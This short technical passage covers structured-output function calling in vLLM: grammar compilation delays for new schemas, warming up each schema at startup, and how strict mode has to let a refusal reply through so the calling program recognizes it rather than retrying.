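New schemas can also cause a delay. According to vLLM, the first call to a named function may take several extra seconds or more while the engine compiles the grammar, though this warning may describe an older engine that was slower than XGrammar-2. A service with a fixed tool list can send one request per schema at startup so no user has to wait.

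Strict mode also has to allow refusals. A model that declines a harmful request has to return something other than the requested call, and the developer's program must recognize that reply as a refusal instead of retrying it as a malformed call.
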